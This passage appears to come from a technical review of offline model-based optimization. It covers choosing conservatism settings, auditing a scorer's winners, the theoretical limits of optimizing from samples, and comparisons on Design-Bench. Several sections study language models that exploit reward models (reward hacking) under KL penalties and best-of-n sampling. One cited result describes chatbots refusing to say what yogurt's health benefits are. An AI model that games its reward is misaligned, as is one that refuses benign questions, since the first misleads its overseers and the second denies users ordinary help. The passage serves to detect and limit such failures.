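Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping early, because exploitation eventually returned even with several rewards. In Uehara and colleagues' image test, stopping at the second checkpoint would have kept most of the improvement without producing any pictures that lacked the requested object. No one could have chosen that checkpoint from the training reward, because the reward didn't depend on whether the object was there.

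## Setting the strength of the constraint and checking the winners

When to stop training is one of many settings that determine how strictly a method treats unfamiliar candidates. Others are the limit τ in COMs, the multiplier k in lower confidence bounds, the weight β in KL penalties, and n in best-of-n sampling. The best value for each depends on how the true objective behaves where there are no data, which the user doesn't know.

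### Defaults, divergence limits and early stopping

The simplest choice is a fixed default, such as the limits that Trabucco and colleagues used for training COMs. A default works if the new task resembles the tasks it was tested on, but the user gets no warning if it doesn't. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that offline methods are sensitive to their settings. The user could hold back some data for tuning, but Kim and colleagues point out that this may mean giving up some of the best examples.

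KL divergence measures how far the search has gone, but the same distance can be much more harmful for one model than for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training language models of three sizes with a bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty. The models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, while the model with 2.8 billion showed severe exploitation at similar divergences.

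Which failures early stopping catches depends on the metrics the user monitors. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends ending a training run if its KL divergence grows too quickly or its training reward falls or stays at zero. These rules save computation on failing runs, but they can miss exploitation because a policy that slowly exploits its scorer has a rising reward.

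*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a stopping rule with a guarantee. The rule assumes a known limit on the angle between the learned and true rewards, treated as vectors, and stops optimization before any true reward within that limit could start to fall. In simulated environments, it prevented a decline every time but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Someone who doesn't know the true reward would also have to guess the angle.

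### A second scorer or a second look at the log

A scorer that played no part in the search can reveal some exploitation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes splitting a set of human comparisons in half, training a scorer on each half, then training chatbots with one scorer and checking them with the other. The two scores diverged when the training reward was high, which suggests that the chatbots were exploiting the first scorer. The paper warns that the scorers may share errors, so their agreement is only weak evidence that no exploitation occurred.

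Disagreement between scorers can also show what has gone wrong. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), chatbots trained mainly to be harmless refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The training scorer rewarded these refusals, but a held-out scorer penalized them.

Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, tested which measures best predict the true performance of generated designs. They hid the better designs from a diffusion model, trained a second scorer on all the designs, and compared five measures in seven combinations of design task and guidance method. The second scorer's average rating of the generated designs was the best predictor in only one combination. The match between its ratings and the values requested from the diffusion model was best in three,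 and a distance between generated and hidden designs was best in two. No measure was reliable enough to use everywhere. The strength of the guidance also made a large difference to true performance, so a poor choice of measure could lead to much worse designs.

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a policy learned from a log would perform, without running it. The estimate usually comes from another learned model with its own settings. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. Their method for choosing between value functions has no such settings and worked on Atari games, but it did worse on tasks with continuous actions, where the value functions were poor. The 2020 study of settings had more encouraging results, and found that careful choices of algorithm and value estimate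 made it possible to rank policies reliably.

Most papers report results for the best settings, which avoids the problem of choosing them, according to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023). *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) considers users who can run a few real trials. Choosing at random which policies to try was competitive with choosing them by offline estimates, so the estimates did little to improve the choice.

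### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A scorer can have a high R², the usual measure of its quality, and still lead a search to a bad candidate, as Ma and Zhao show with a simple example. Suppose that half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. The scorer scores every candidate correctly except one of the worthless ones, which it rates at 1.1. Its R² is 0.995, but a search for the highest score picks that worthless candidate.

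*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) found that a scorer can lead to bad final designs even when its error on out-of-distribution designs is small, so measuring that error doesn't solve the problem.

Checking random candidates has a similar weakness. If a scorer badly overrates 0.1% of candidates, a search that screens 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and a search that screens 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. In the worst case, where the overrated candidates outscore all others, these are also the chances of choosing one.

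The actual risk can be far lower. Ma and Zhao trained two linear scorers the same way, and each overrated about 25% of candidates. In searches over pools of 1,000, one scorer almost never chose an overrated candidate and the other almost always did. The result depended on whether the errors fell on the highest-scoring candidates, and a random sample contains few of those.

### Auditing the winners

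Ma and Zhao therefore propose an audit that repeats the real search and measures only what it selects:

1. Draw a pool of candidates from the same source as the real search, and of the same size.
2. Let the scorer choose the winner.
3. Measure the winner's true value.
4. Record whether the scorer overrated it by more than a tolerance set in advance.
5. Repeat with fresh pools, and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

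If none of 300 winners fails, the user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. In general, the audit needs about (1/ρ) ln(1/δ) measurements, where ρ is the acceptable failure rate and δ is the chance of a wrong conclusion. For a search that screens 100 candidates, getting the same assurance from random candidates would take about 30,000 measurements, because the user would have to show that the scorer overrates at most 0.01% of them. The calculation requires only independent repetitions of the search, so a round could also be a complete gradient search from a new starting point.

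An honest prediction isn't necessarily a good choice, so the audit has three versions. The table gives the cost of each at 95% confidence, for pools of 100:

| What the user wants to know | What each round measures | True evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the scorer overrates at most 1% of winners | The winner | About 300 |
| What value at least 80% of winners will reach | The winner | 120 |
| Whether at most 10% of winners are much worse than the best in their pool | The winner and one fresh candidate | At least 5,990 |

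The second version needs no tolerance. The user measures 120 winners and takes the twelfth-lowest value as the floor. If the scorer is poor, the floor is low but still valid.

The third version takes a lot of resources. Finding the best candidate in each pool is impractical, so it instead counts how often a fresh candidate beats the winner by more than a tolerance. Any of the 100 candidates in a real pool could beat the winner, so this rate must be below 0.1% to guarantee a failure rate below 10%.

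Ma and Zhao prove that any audit giving this third guarantee needs a number of measurements that grows at least as fast as N/ρ, where N is the pool size. The proof starts with a safe case, in which all candidates are equally good, so the scorer's choice can't matter. It then divides the candidates that the scorer rates lowest into N/4ρ equal groups and makes one group excellent, so that the scorer misses the best candidates often enough to fail. An auditor can tell this case from the safe one only by measuring a candidate in the excellent group, and the scores don't show which group that is.

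For N = 100 and ρ = 0.1 there are 250 groups, and the proof requires only about 112 measurements on average, far fewer than 5,990. The result therefore describes how the number of measurements grows, and another audit could still need fewer by a constant factor. A scorer that fails this version also isn't necessarily bad. Even with a perfect scorer, a fresh candidate is sometimes better than the best of a pool, and on one test problem with several nearly equal peaks, perfect predictions could not pass.

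### How well the audit worked

Ma and Zhao tested the audit on three tasks for which they knew every true value: 1,152 settings of one machine-learning method, 576 settings of another, and 15,625 neural-network designs. They trained 432 scorers, half on representative data and half only on candidates below the median. They then compared each scorer's audit result with its actual shortfall from the best candidate in pools of 100. The table shows the rank correlations, with 120 rounds (240 measurements) for each audit:

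| Task | Training data | Audit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Representative | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees | Below the median | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector machines | Representative | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector machines | Below the median | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Neural networks | Representative | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Neural networks | Below the median | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The audit should do well here because it is a small sample of the kind of search the correlation describes. The more useful finding is that R² was a fair guide on two tasks and a poor one on the third, and that the R² values could not be used to tell which tasks were which. These 120 rounds were enough to compare scorers, but far too few for the guarantee that requires 5,990 measurements.

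The audit was still necessary after conservative training. Ma and Zhao used the same method to train two scorers to predict low. One overrated 9.0% of random candidates and caused no trouble, while the other overrated 11.6% of random candidates and 30% of its winners.

With an audited scorer, Ma and Zhao needed 25 times fewer true evaluations than random sampling did to find neural networks in the top 1%. For a project that needed 100 such networks, the saving was 14-fold, counting the training labels and the audit. Random sampling is a weak baseline, though, and a search that learned from its own evaluations would narrow the gap.

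Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, ran a similar check on language models. They compared 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers of known correctness per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average. They used half of the prompts to choose a limit on n and tested it on the other half. In those six cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with taking the highest-scoring of all 32. Across all 65, it added less than one point.

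Their results also show that an ordinary measure can work well. How often a reward model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one predicted the need for a limit almost as well as the check of the top answers did, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.98. This measure depends on the order of the predictions, which is what a search uses, whereas R² also depends on their size.

### Calibrated limits for each candidate

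Conformal prediction uses a scorer's errors on measured candidates to calculate a lower limit on the true value of each new one. The limit is normally reliable only if the new candidates come from the same source as the measured ones. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Choi, 2026) reports a synthetic test in which limits that should have held for 90% of candidates held for only 41.6% of those a search proposed. Choi's method gives more weight to measured candidates that resemble the search's proposals. Its limits held 99.0% of the time but were so strict that only 16.7% of the proposals qualified.

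Choi's guarantee covers a typical proposal, and the highest-scoring proposal isn't typical. In Ma and Zhao's tests on winners, the ordinary, unweighted limits failed up to 99% of the time instead of the intended 20%. The audit's value floor, with the same 120 measurements, failed at most 15% of the time.

*Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) gives a method for choosing between settings before anyone tests the resulting designs. The method combines predictions for each setting's designs with held-out measurements to predict which settings will meet the user's target, which may be none of them. Its guarantee requires knowing the ratio between the probability that a setting produces a given design and the probability that the source of the measurements does. This ratio is hard to estimate when the search is strong, because few measured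 candidates resemble its designs.

### When an audit expires

An audit is valid only for the scorer, source of candidates and strength of search it tested. A retrained scorer needs a new audit, because two scorers trained with the same recipe can behave in opposite ways. The new audit can't count the scorer's own predictions as measurements. Ma and Zhao give an example with two candidates in which a scorer that ranks them in the wrong order becomes increasingly confident in that ranking without any real measurements.

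If the source of candidates changes, the failure rate can rise by as much as N times the size of the change. With pools of 100, a change affecting 1% of the probability could in theory make an audit worthless. The effect Ma and Zhao measured was much smaller. When they mixed in more weak neural networks, the value floors didn't exceed the promised 20% failure rate until the change reached about 20%. Repeating the audit with 120 new measurements restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. A user rarely knows how much the source has changed, so repeating the audit is safer than estimating how much the failure rate has risen.

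A stronger search needs a new audit too. Suppose a scorer is wrong only about the top 0.01% of its ranking. The best of 32 samples will come from that region 0.3% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of 10,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that nothing can be inferred about larger values of n from a curve that is still rising at the largest n tested.

### A procedure for choosing the strength

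A user who can afford some true evaluations can combine these ideas:

1. Choose several strengths, and begin with the strictest.
2. At each one, run the search several times from new starting points and keep the winner of each run.
3. Measure the winners, and count invalid designs as failures instead of dropping them.
4. Plot the average predicted value and the average true value against the strength.
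5. Loosen the constraint until the gap between the two curves grows as fast as the predicted value.
6. Measure new winners at the chosen strength, and report their average.

The line fitted to x − x²/4 on [0, 1] shows why the fifth step doesn't call for stopping as soon as the gap widens. Here a looser constraint means a longer range to search:

| Range ends at | Predicted value | True value | Gap |
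|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 2.0 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 2.5 | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 3.0 | 2.29 | 0.75 | 1.54 |

The gap between the predicted and true values widens from the start, although the true value rises until x = 2. Between 1.5 and 2, the prediction rises by 0.38 and the gap by 0.31, so the true value rises by only about 0.07. Between 2 and 2.5, the gap grows by more than the prediction, so the true value falls. If a bad winner would be dangerous rather than just disappointing, it makes sense to stop at the first clear widening and accept a smaller gain.

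Stopping at the first decline assumes the true value has only one peak. For best-of-n sampling, Gui and colleagues prove that there is only one peak whenever the average true value rises and then falls along the scorer's ranking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, which calculates the best strength directly from a one-time sample of true rewards.

The differences near the peak are small, so a few winners may not be enough to detect them. If single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, telling an average of 0.94 from one of 1.00 takes about 20 winners at each strength. Choosing the worse of two settings this similar does little harm. The sixth step is necessary because the optimizer's curse also applies to picking the setting with the best measured average.

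There may also be no single best strength. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes robot tests that replaced the top-scoring action with a random choice favoring high scores. No degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scorer error. The user has to decide in advance how much each outcome matters.

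### Signs of exploitation without true values

Some warning signs are easy to check, such as a winner whose score is higher than any value in the training data. Ma and Zhao tested this on 120 scorers, 27 of which were bad, meaning that they chose an overrated winner more than half the time in pools of 1,000. For linear scorers, how far the winner's score exceeded the training values identified the bad scorers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. The distance from the top ten candidates to the nearest training example did nearly as well, at 0.97. Neither sign worked for boosted trees (0.37 and 0.35), though only seven of those scorers were bad. A score above the training values can also be correct, since the aim is usually to find candidates better than those in the data.

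Disagreement with a held-out scorer is more informative if it grows as the search gets stronger, because a constant difference may only mean that the two scorers use different scales.

Winners that look alike are another sign. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) reports a search that maximized only a docking score, a computed estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein. The winners were greasy, carbon-rich molecules, which tend to get good docking scores but dissolve poorly and bind to many proteins.

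However, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that training with a KL penalty reduces variety even when the scorer is right. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one of two synonyms and the reference policy uses both equally often. A reward model that fits these preferences gives the more popular word a reward 0.41 higher, and with β = 0.1 the trained policy uses that word 98% of the time. If the winners are similar, it therefore makes sense to find out what they have in common and measure a few of them, giving priority to any shared feature that there is no reason to expect the true objective to favor.

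## Estimating how much improvement is given up

Even with a well-chosen constraint, a search usually falls short of the best possible candidate. Part of the shortfall comes from how conservative the method is, and a different method could recover it. The rest comes from the data, which may not contain the information needed to find anything better.

### Functions that are easy to learn but impossible to optimize from samples

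Suppose an advertiser can rent 100 billboards in a city with ten districts of 100 billboards each. In each of nine districts, all the billboards stand on one road and reach the same 1,000 people. In the tenth, every billboard reaches a different 1,000 people. No one sees billboards in two districts, so the advertiser does best by renting the whole tenth district, which reaches 100,000 people.

The advertiser has thousands of records of past campaigns, but each used at most one billboard per district. A scorer that predicts 1,000 people per billboard is exactly right about every record and about any new campaign of this kind. But no number of such records would show which district is the good one. If the good district is equally likely to be any of the ten, the advertiser can't do better on average than renting ten billboards in each, which reaches 19,000 people.

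*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proves a general version of this for coverage functions, which add up the value of everything that a chosen set of items covers. A scorer can learn to predict the values of nearly all new samples to within any chosen percentage. When the function is known, repeatedly adding the item that contributes most achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. But an algorithm that has only random samples, whose number may grow as any fixed power of the number of items n, can guarantee at most about 2^(−c√(log n)) of the best value, for some positive constant c. This share shrinks towards zero as n grows, however long the algorithm runs.

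The proof works even when the records are more helpful than the advertiser's. It divides a small share of the items at random into groups, one of which is good. All the other items are "masking" items. The first few items from any group add the same value, so the good group stands out only in a sample that contains many of its items, which small samples almost never do. Large samples almost always include enough masking items to cover everything, so their values give no information about the groups. Even an algorithm that works out the groups can't identify the good one.

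*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes similar results by Balkanski and Singer for minimizing convex functions and submodular functions (those with diminishing returns). Some classes of these functions, with values between 0 and 1, are learnable and are easy to minimize when the function is known. But no algorithm using a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum.

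Lyu and colleagues prove an upper limit on ranking error. This is a weaker result, because a method could still do well when the best designs are far from the data.

The impossibility results concern worst cases, using functions constructed so that samples don't reveal the best solutions. Balkanski and colleagues also found objectives for which samples are enough. If each item adds a fixed amount, estimating each item's average contribution from random samples and choosing the items with the highest estimates is nearly optimal. If other items can reduce an item's contribution by at most a share c, an optimizer can use samples to reach about (1 − c)² of the best value, or 64% for c = 0.2.

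More detailed records can help too. Qian and colleagues describe work by Chen, Sun and others in which each sample shows what the chosen items covered as well as the total. An algorithm can then guarantee a constant share of the best value, under certain conditions on the samples. In the advertiser's case, someone with lists of the people reached could identify the good district, because in the other nine every billboard reaches the same people.

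Another option is to set a weaker goal, which is to compete with the best of a fresh set of samples. Qian and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm can do this if and only if the function is learnable in the sense above. For the advertiser, this would mean matching the best campaign with one billboard per district, which reaches 10,000 people.

### Accuracy along the path of the search

A scorer that is accurate for most candidates can still be wrong about the few that affect the search result. Qian and colleagues require accuracy only for the candidates that the search evaluates while it runs on the scorer. If each of those predictions is within a factor of 1 ± β of the true value, a greedy search, which adds one item at a time, is guaranteed to reach at least a certain share of the best possible value. The table applies their formula for this share to objectives with diminishing returns.

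| Largest error along the path (β) | Guaranteed share, 10 items | Guaranteed share, 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 5% | 42% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

The guarantee weakens quickly because errors can affect every choice, and a longer search makes more choices.

For a search that follows gradients, guarantees depend on how accurate the scorer's slope is. In convex minimization, the shortfall after many steps is at most ζD, where ζ is the largest gradient error along the path and D is the width of the search range. A small gradient error is therefore sufficient for a small shortfall, but it is not necessary, as the line fitted to x − x²/4 shows. (Maximizing this function is the same as minimizing its negative, which is convex.) On [0, 2], the line's slope is wrong by up to 0.75, so the bound is 1.5. The true values there only range from 0 to 1, so the bound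 guarantees nothing, yet the search still ends at the true optimum, x = 2.

This is a good reason to use conservative methods, since a scorer doesn't have to be accurate everywhere if the search stays where it is accurate. But the user can't check the scorer's accuracy along the search path without measuring candidates there. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory motivates their method, UGTL, but doesn't prove that it works. UGTL links recorded designs into chains of nearby designs with rising values, then trains a diffusion model to continue such chains towards values higher than any in the data.

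### Combining familiar parts

Suppose a bicycle maker has rated three bicycles and wants to know whether to build a fourth:

| Frame | Wheels | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2 |
| New | Old | 5 |
| Old | New | 6 |
| New | New | Not measured |

If a bicycle's value is the sum of its frame's and wheels' contributions, the new frame adds 3 and the new wheels add 4, so the fourth bicycle is worth 9. It is a new combination of familiar parts. A method that accepts only measured combinations would choose the bicycle worth 6 and give up an improvement of 3. But if the new wheels rub against the new frame, the fourth bicycle may be worth nothing, and the three measurements can't rule this out. The estimated improvement of 3 therefore depends on assuming that the contributions add.

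In *Functional Graphical Models*, Kuba, Uehara and colleagues (2024) generalize this reasoning. They draw a graph that links two variables unless their contributions to the objective can be separated. The objective is then a sum of smaller functions, one for each maximal clique (a group of variables that are all linked to each other and that isn't part of a larger such group). They prove that the data need to cover only the best settings of each clique, not the best design as a whole.

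With 20 components, four options for each, and data spread evenly over all combinations, the best design makes up about one in 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) examples. But if every clique has two components, the best setting of each clique appears in one in 16.

Pessimism alone doesn't provide this advantage. As in learning a policy from a log, pessimism means the data doesn't have to cover bad designs, but it must still cover the best one. Kuba and colleagues point out that if one assumes no structure and treats every unmeasured design as worthless, the search returns the best design in the data.

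Combining parts works only if the best setting of each part appears somewhere in the data, so it wouldn't help with x − x²/4, whose optimum, x = 2, lies outside the data. The parts must also vary separately. If the maker had rated only the two mixed bicycles, nobody could work out each part's contribution. To account for this, the guarantee includes a factor of √(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the largest correlation between the contributions of two cliques. The factor is 3.2 for σ = 0.9 and infinite for σ = 1.

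Whether an objective splits into parts depends on how one describes the designs. For example, x₁x₂ is not a sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂, but it equals u²/2 − v²/2, where u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. If x₁ and x₂ follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so do u and v, so one can't tell from the distribution of the designs which description is better. Kuba, Abbeel and Levine (2024) prove in *Cliqueformer* that for any data with positive density in two or more dimensions, there is an objective in which every pair of variables interacts under one Gaussian description and no pair interacts under another.

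*Functional Graphical Models* finds its graph by removing the link between two variables if the average of xᵢxⱼf(x) over Gaussian data is close to zero. This test can remove links it should keep. The average is zero for separable variables, but it is also zero for the objective x₁²x₂², which can't be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂.

Cliqueformer instead fixes the split in advance and trains an encoder to turn each design into a code that fits it, usually with overlapping groups of three numbers. A small network rates each group, and the scorer averages the ratings. Training also pushes the codes in each group towards a standard Gaussian. The search follows the gradient but shrinks the code slightly towards zero at each step, which keeps each group's values close to those seen in training even when the combination of groups is new. Kuba and colleagues present this as an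 alternative to explicit conservatism but acknowledge that the shrinking limits how far the search can go.

They compared it with seven other methods. In the table, 1 is the value of the best design in the data, and each result is the average value of the ten best of 1,000 proposals.

| Task | Plain ascent | COMs | Cliqueformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 11 hidden variables | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
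| Synthetic, 61 hidden variables | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Superconductor | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.99 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| Gene activity, HEPG2 cells | 2.16 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| Gene activity, K562 cells | 2.11 | 1.80 | 3.15 |

In the synthetic tasks, invalid designs score zero and the objective is built to split into parts, as Cliqueformer assumes. Conservative training kept COMs from scoring zero, but their results fell as the number of variables grew, while Cliqueformer's didn't. Cliqueformer's top ten designs still averaged well below the best recorded design on these tasks, even though its assumption held. On three of the four other tasks, COMs did worse than plain gradient ascent.

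### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Design-Bench hides the best recorded designs from the methods, so we can estimate how much improvement each method gives up. Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five of its tasks, with 128 proposals and eight runs per method. The table gives their results as the share of the hidden improvement that a method recovered, where 0% means matching the best visible design and 100% means matching the best hidden one.

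| Task | Plain ascent | COMs | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −67% | 81% | 90% |
| D'Kitty | −27% | 56% | 61% |
| Superconductor | 18% | 10% | 23% |
| TF Bind 8 | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| TF Bind 10 | 34% | 33% | 39% |

COMs avoided the failures of plain ascent on the two robot tasks. They gave up some improvement on superconductors and almost none on the DNA tasks, where the differences from plain ascent were smaller than the variation between runs.

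UGTL had the best mean rank, 3.1, followed by a ranking method at 4.8. COMs came eighth at 10.3, just ahead of three versions of plain ascent (11.6 to 12.0). Other methods meant to keep the search near the data ranked lower, with invariant features 14th, CbAS 21st and RoMA 23rd. The method from *Functional Graphical Models*, which splits the objective, also ranked lower, at 15th.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are. COMs averaged 0.784 over the five tasks, much closer to UGTL's 0.816 than to plain ascent's 0.650. But one task can distort an average. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search without a conservative scorer, ranked 12th, yet it had the highest average, 0.897, because it scored 1.712 on Ant, where its results varied greatly between runs.

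Whether COMs rank above plain ascent depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Methods | Plain ascent, mean rank | COMs, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 25 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Yang and colleagues (SPADE) | 24 | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| Fadhel and colleagues | 10 | 5.17 | 6.08 |
| Kuba and colleagues (Cliqueformer) | 8 | 5.00 | 4.38 |

*Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compares methods when the data are scarce and poor. Each method received the measured values of only the worst 1% of designs. COMs beat plain ascent on Ant, by 0.908 to 0.734, but did worse on the other five tasks.

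The largest loss was on TF Bind 8, where COMs scored 0.438 and plain ascent scored 0.782. The COMs score was the same in every run and almost equal to 0.439, the value of the best design in the full offline dataset. Fadhel and colleagues say they started the searches from designs in that dataset, with the designs' values hidden. COMs may therefore have returned one of their starting points.

Fadhel and colleagues' own method, OptBias, scored 0.945 on TF Bind 8 and had the best mean rank, 1.33. It uses the few measurements to generate many smooth artificial objectives, trains a scorer on searches through them, and then adjusts the scorer to the real data. As with the bicycles, the method gets beyond the data by assuming something about the objective, in this case that it resembles the artificial ones, and it could fail if that assumption is wrong.

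### Searches with several objectives

Designers often want several things at once, such as a motor that is both light and efficient. The Pareto front is the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, studied what happens as the data move away from this front. They prove that

distance of the proposals from the front ≥ distance of the data from the front − difference between proposals and data

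where the distances are average squared distances between results, and the difference compares the two distributions of results. A method that reproduces the distribution of results in the data can't get any closer to the front than the data are.

Holly and colleagues' proof doesn't show that improvement requires unfamiliar designs, because the inequality concerns only the results. The fourth bicycle, for example, has familiar parts but a value unlike any in the data.

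The experiment compared generative and evolutionary methods on standard test problems as the best designs were repeatedly removed. The generative methods used diffusion or flow models. The evolutionary methods trained scorers, then searched them by repeatedly changing and selecting designs. The error is the average distance of the proposals from the Pareto front.

| Distance of data from front | Error, evolutionary | Error, generative | Difference from data, evolutionary | Difference from data, generative |
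|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.461 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.545 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.632 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

As the data got worse, the evolutionary methods moved further from it, while the generative methods did not. This supports Holly and colleagues' view that generative methods give up improvement by staying close to the data. But staying close can't fully explain the generative methods' larger error, which was already three times that of the evolutionary methods when both groups were equally far from the data. Some of the evolutionary methods also used conservatively trained scorers, including COMs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conservatism.

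### What the best of 128 proposals hides

Holly and colleagues found that generative and evolutionary methods scored about equally well on hypervolume, the usual measure, which is higher when a set of proposals contains a wider range of good trade-offs. On one problem, the best generative method had the higher hypervolume, 5.67 against 5.57, but its average distance from the front was 0.18, compared with 0.05 for the best evolutionary method. A few good proposals can produce a high hypervolume even if the rest are poor.

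Design-Bench scores have the same weakness when they count only the best of 128 proposals. If 98% of a method's proposals are worthless and the other 2% are excellent, a batch of 128 contains at least one excellent design 92% of the time. In TF Bind 8, even 128 sequences picked at random would include at least one from the top 1% about 72% of the time.

Qian et al., Fadhel et al., and Lyu et al. report only the best result in their main comparisons. Papers that also report medians show that this can hide how weak the typical designs are. In the tests of RoMA, for example, plain ascent's best designs were on average better than the best training example, but its median designs were worse.

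The best result is the right measure for a laboratory that can test all 128 designs. Someone who can build only one aircraft should care more about the median, or about the design with the highest predicted value. None of these measures directly shows how many proposals were exploits. Counting them would require comparing each proposal's predicted value with its true value.

### When the judge is also a learned model

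The superconductor task takes its "true" values from a fitted model, so a search that goes far from the data can exploit errors in both that model and its own scorer. Plain ascent's advantage over COMs on this task is therefore weak evidence that staying close to the data sacrificed real improvement. The same may apply to Cliqueformer's score of 1.43. The gene-activity tasks probably share this weakness, since no table of measurements could cover all 4²⁰⁰ possible 200-letter sequences.

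The robot tasks use simulators, which evaluate unusual designs more reliably but may still differ from real robots. The two TF Bind tasks come closest to laboratory evidence because they use measured binding strengths. On both tasks, COMs gave up almost no improvement compared with plain ascent when trained on the full offline data, but they gave up a great deal on TF Bind 8 when trained on only the worst 1%.

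But the TF Bind tasks are of little use for studying proposals far from the data, since the TF Bind 8 data contain half of all possible sequences. The TF Bind 10 data contain only about 5%, but each ten-letter sequence has 30 neighbors that differ by one letter. If the data were a random sample, 77% of all sequences would have at least one neighbor in the data.

None of these comparisons involved making and measuring a new protein, molecule or material. A direct test would take proposals at several distances from the training data, make and measure all of them, and report every result. It would show how quickly the success rate falls with distance, and whether the successes further away are good enough to justify the extra failures.

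## Collecting new labels to widen the search

A user who can measure a few candidates just outside the region the data covers can also use the results to search further, by adding them to the dataset, retraining the scorer and searching again. For example, if the objective is x − x²/4 and the data comes from [0, 1], the best measured point is x = 1. Measuring at x = 1.5, 2 and 2.5 gives values of 0.94, 1.00 and 0.94. These three measurements are enough to find the optimum at x = 2, where the value is 0.25 higher than the best a search confined to the data can reach.

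### Why the sign of the uncertainty term changes

A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted score. A search that will measure the candidate it chooses often adds that multiple instead, which gives an upper confidence bound, μ + kσ. Suppose candidate A has a predicted score of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and candidate B has a predicted score of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.3. With k = 1, the lower bounds are 0.65 for A and 0.30 for B, which favors A. The upper bounds are 0.75 for A and 0.90 for B, which favors B.

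Both rules can be right. Suppose A is worth exactly 0.7, and B is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3. Someone who can choose only once should take A, because B is worth 0.6 on average. Someone who will choose repeatedly can try B once and then keep the better of the two, which makes each later choice worth 0.8 on average. Compared with always taking A, the trial loses 0.1 on average and each later choice gains 0.1, so trying B gives a higher average total if there are at least three choices.

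An optimistic search also corrects its own mistakes, because it measures the candidates it overrates. A pessimistic search never measures a good candidate that it wrongly rates low, so that mistake remains. But correcting a mistake doesn't help if the choice it led to can't be undone.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs optimism with online training on human preferences and pessimism with offline training, and describes how best to apply them to language models as an open research question. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called VPO that builds optimism into the reward model. It chooses the reward model that minimizes

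(misfit to the comparisons) − α × (best value a policy could reach if the reward model were right)

Among reward models that fit the data about equally well, this method favors the one that predicts the highest reward. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the method pessimistic.

### Retraining the generator on the best candidates

New measurements can also improve the generator that limits a latent-space search. Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, point out that a generator trained on mostly poor candidates also devotes most of its latent space to poor candidates. Their remedy is to retrain it periodically on all the data, including new measurements, with each candidate weighted in proportion to

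1 / (kN + rank)

where N is the number of candidates and the best one has rank 0. With 250,000 molecules and k = 0.001, the top 1% get about 35% of the total weight. If the search finds 50 molecules better than all the others, they get 2.6% of the weight instead of 0.02%, so a few good discoveries can change the generator noticeably. Poor discoveries change it very little.

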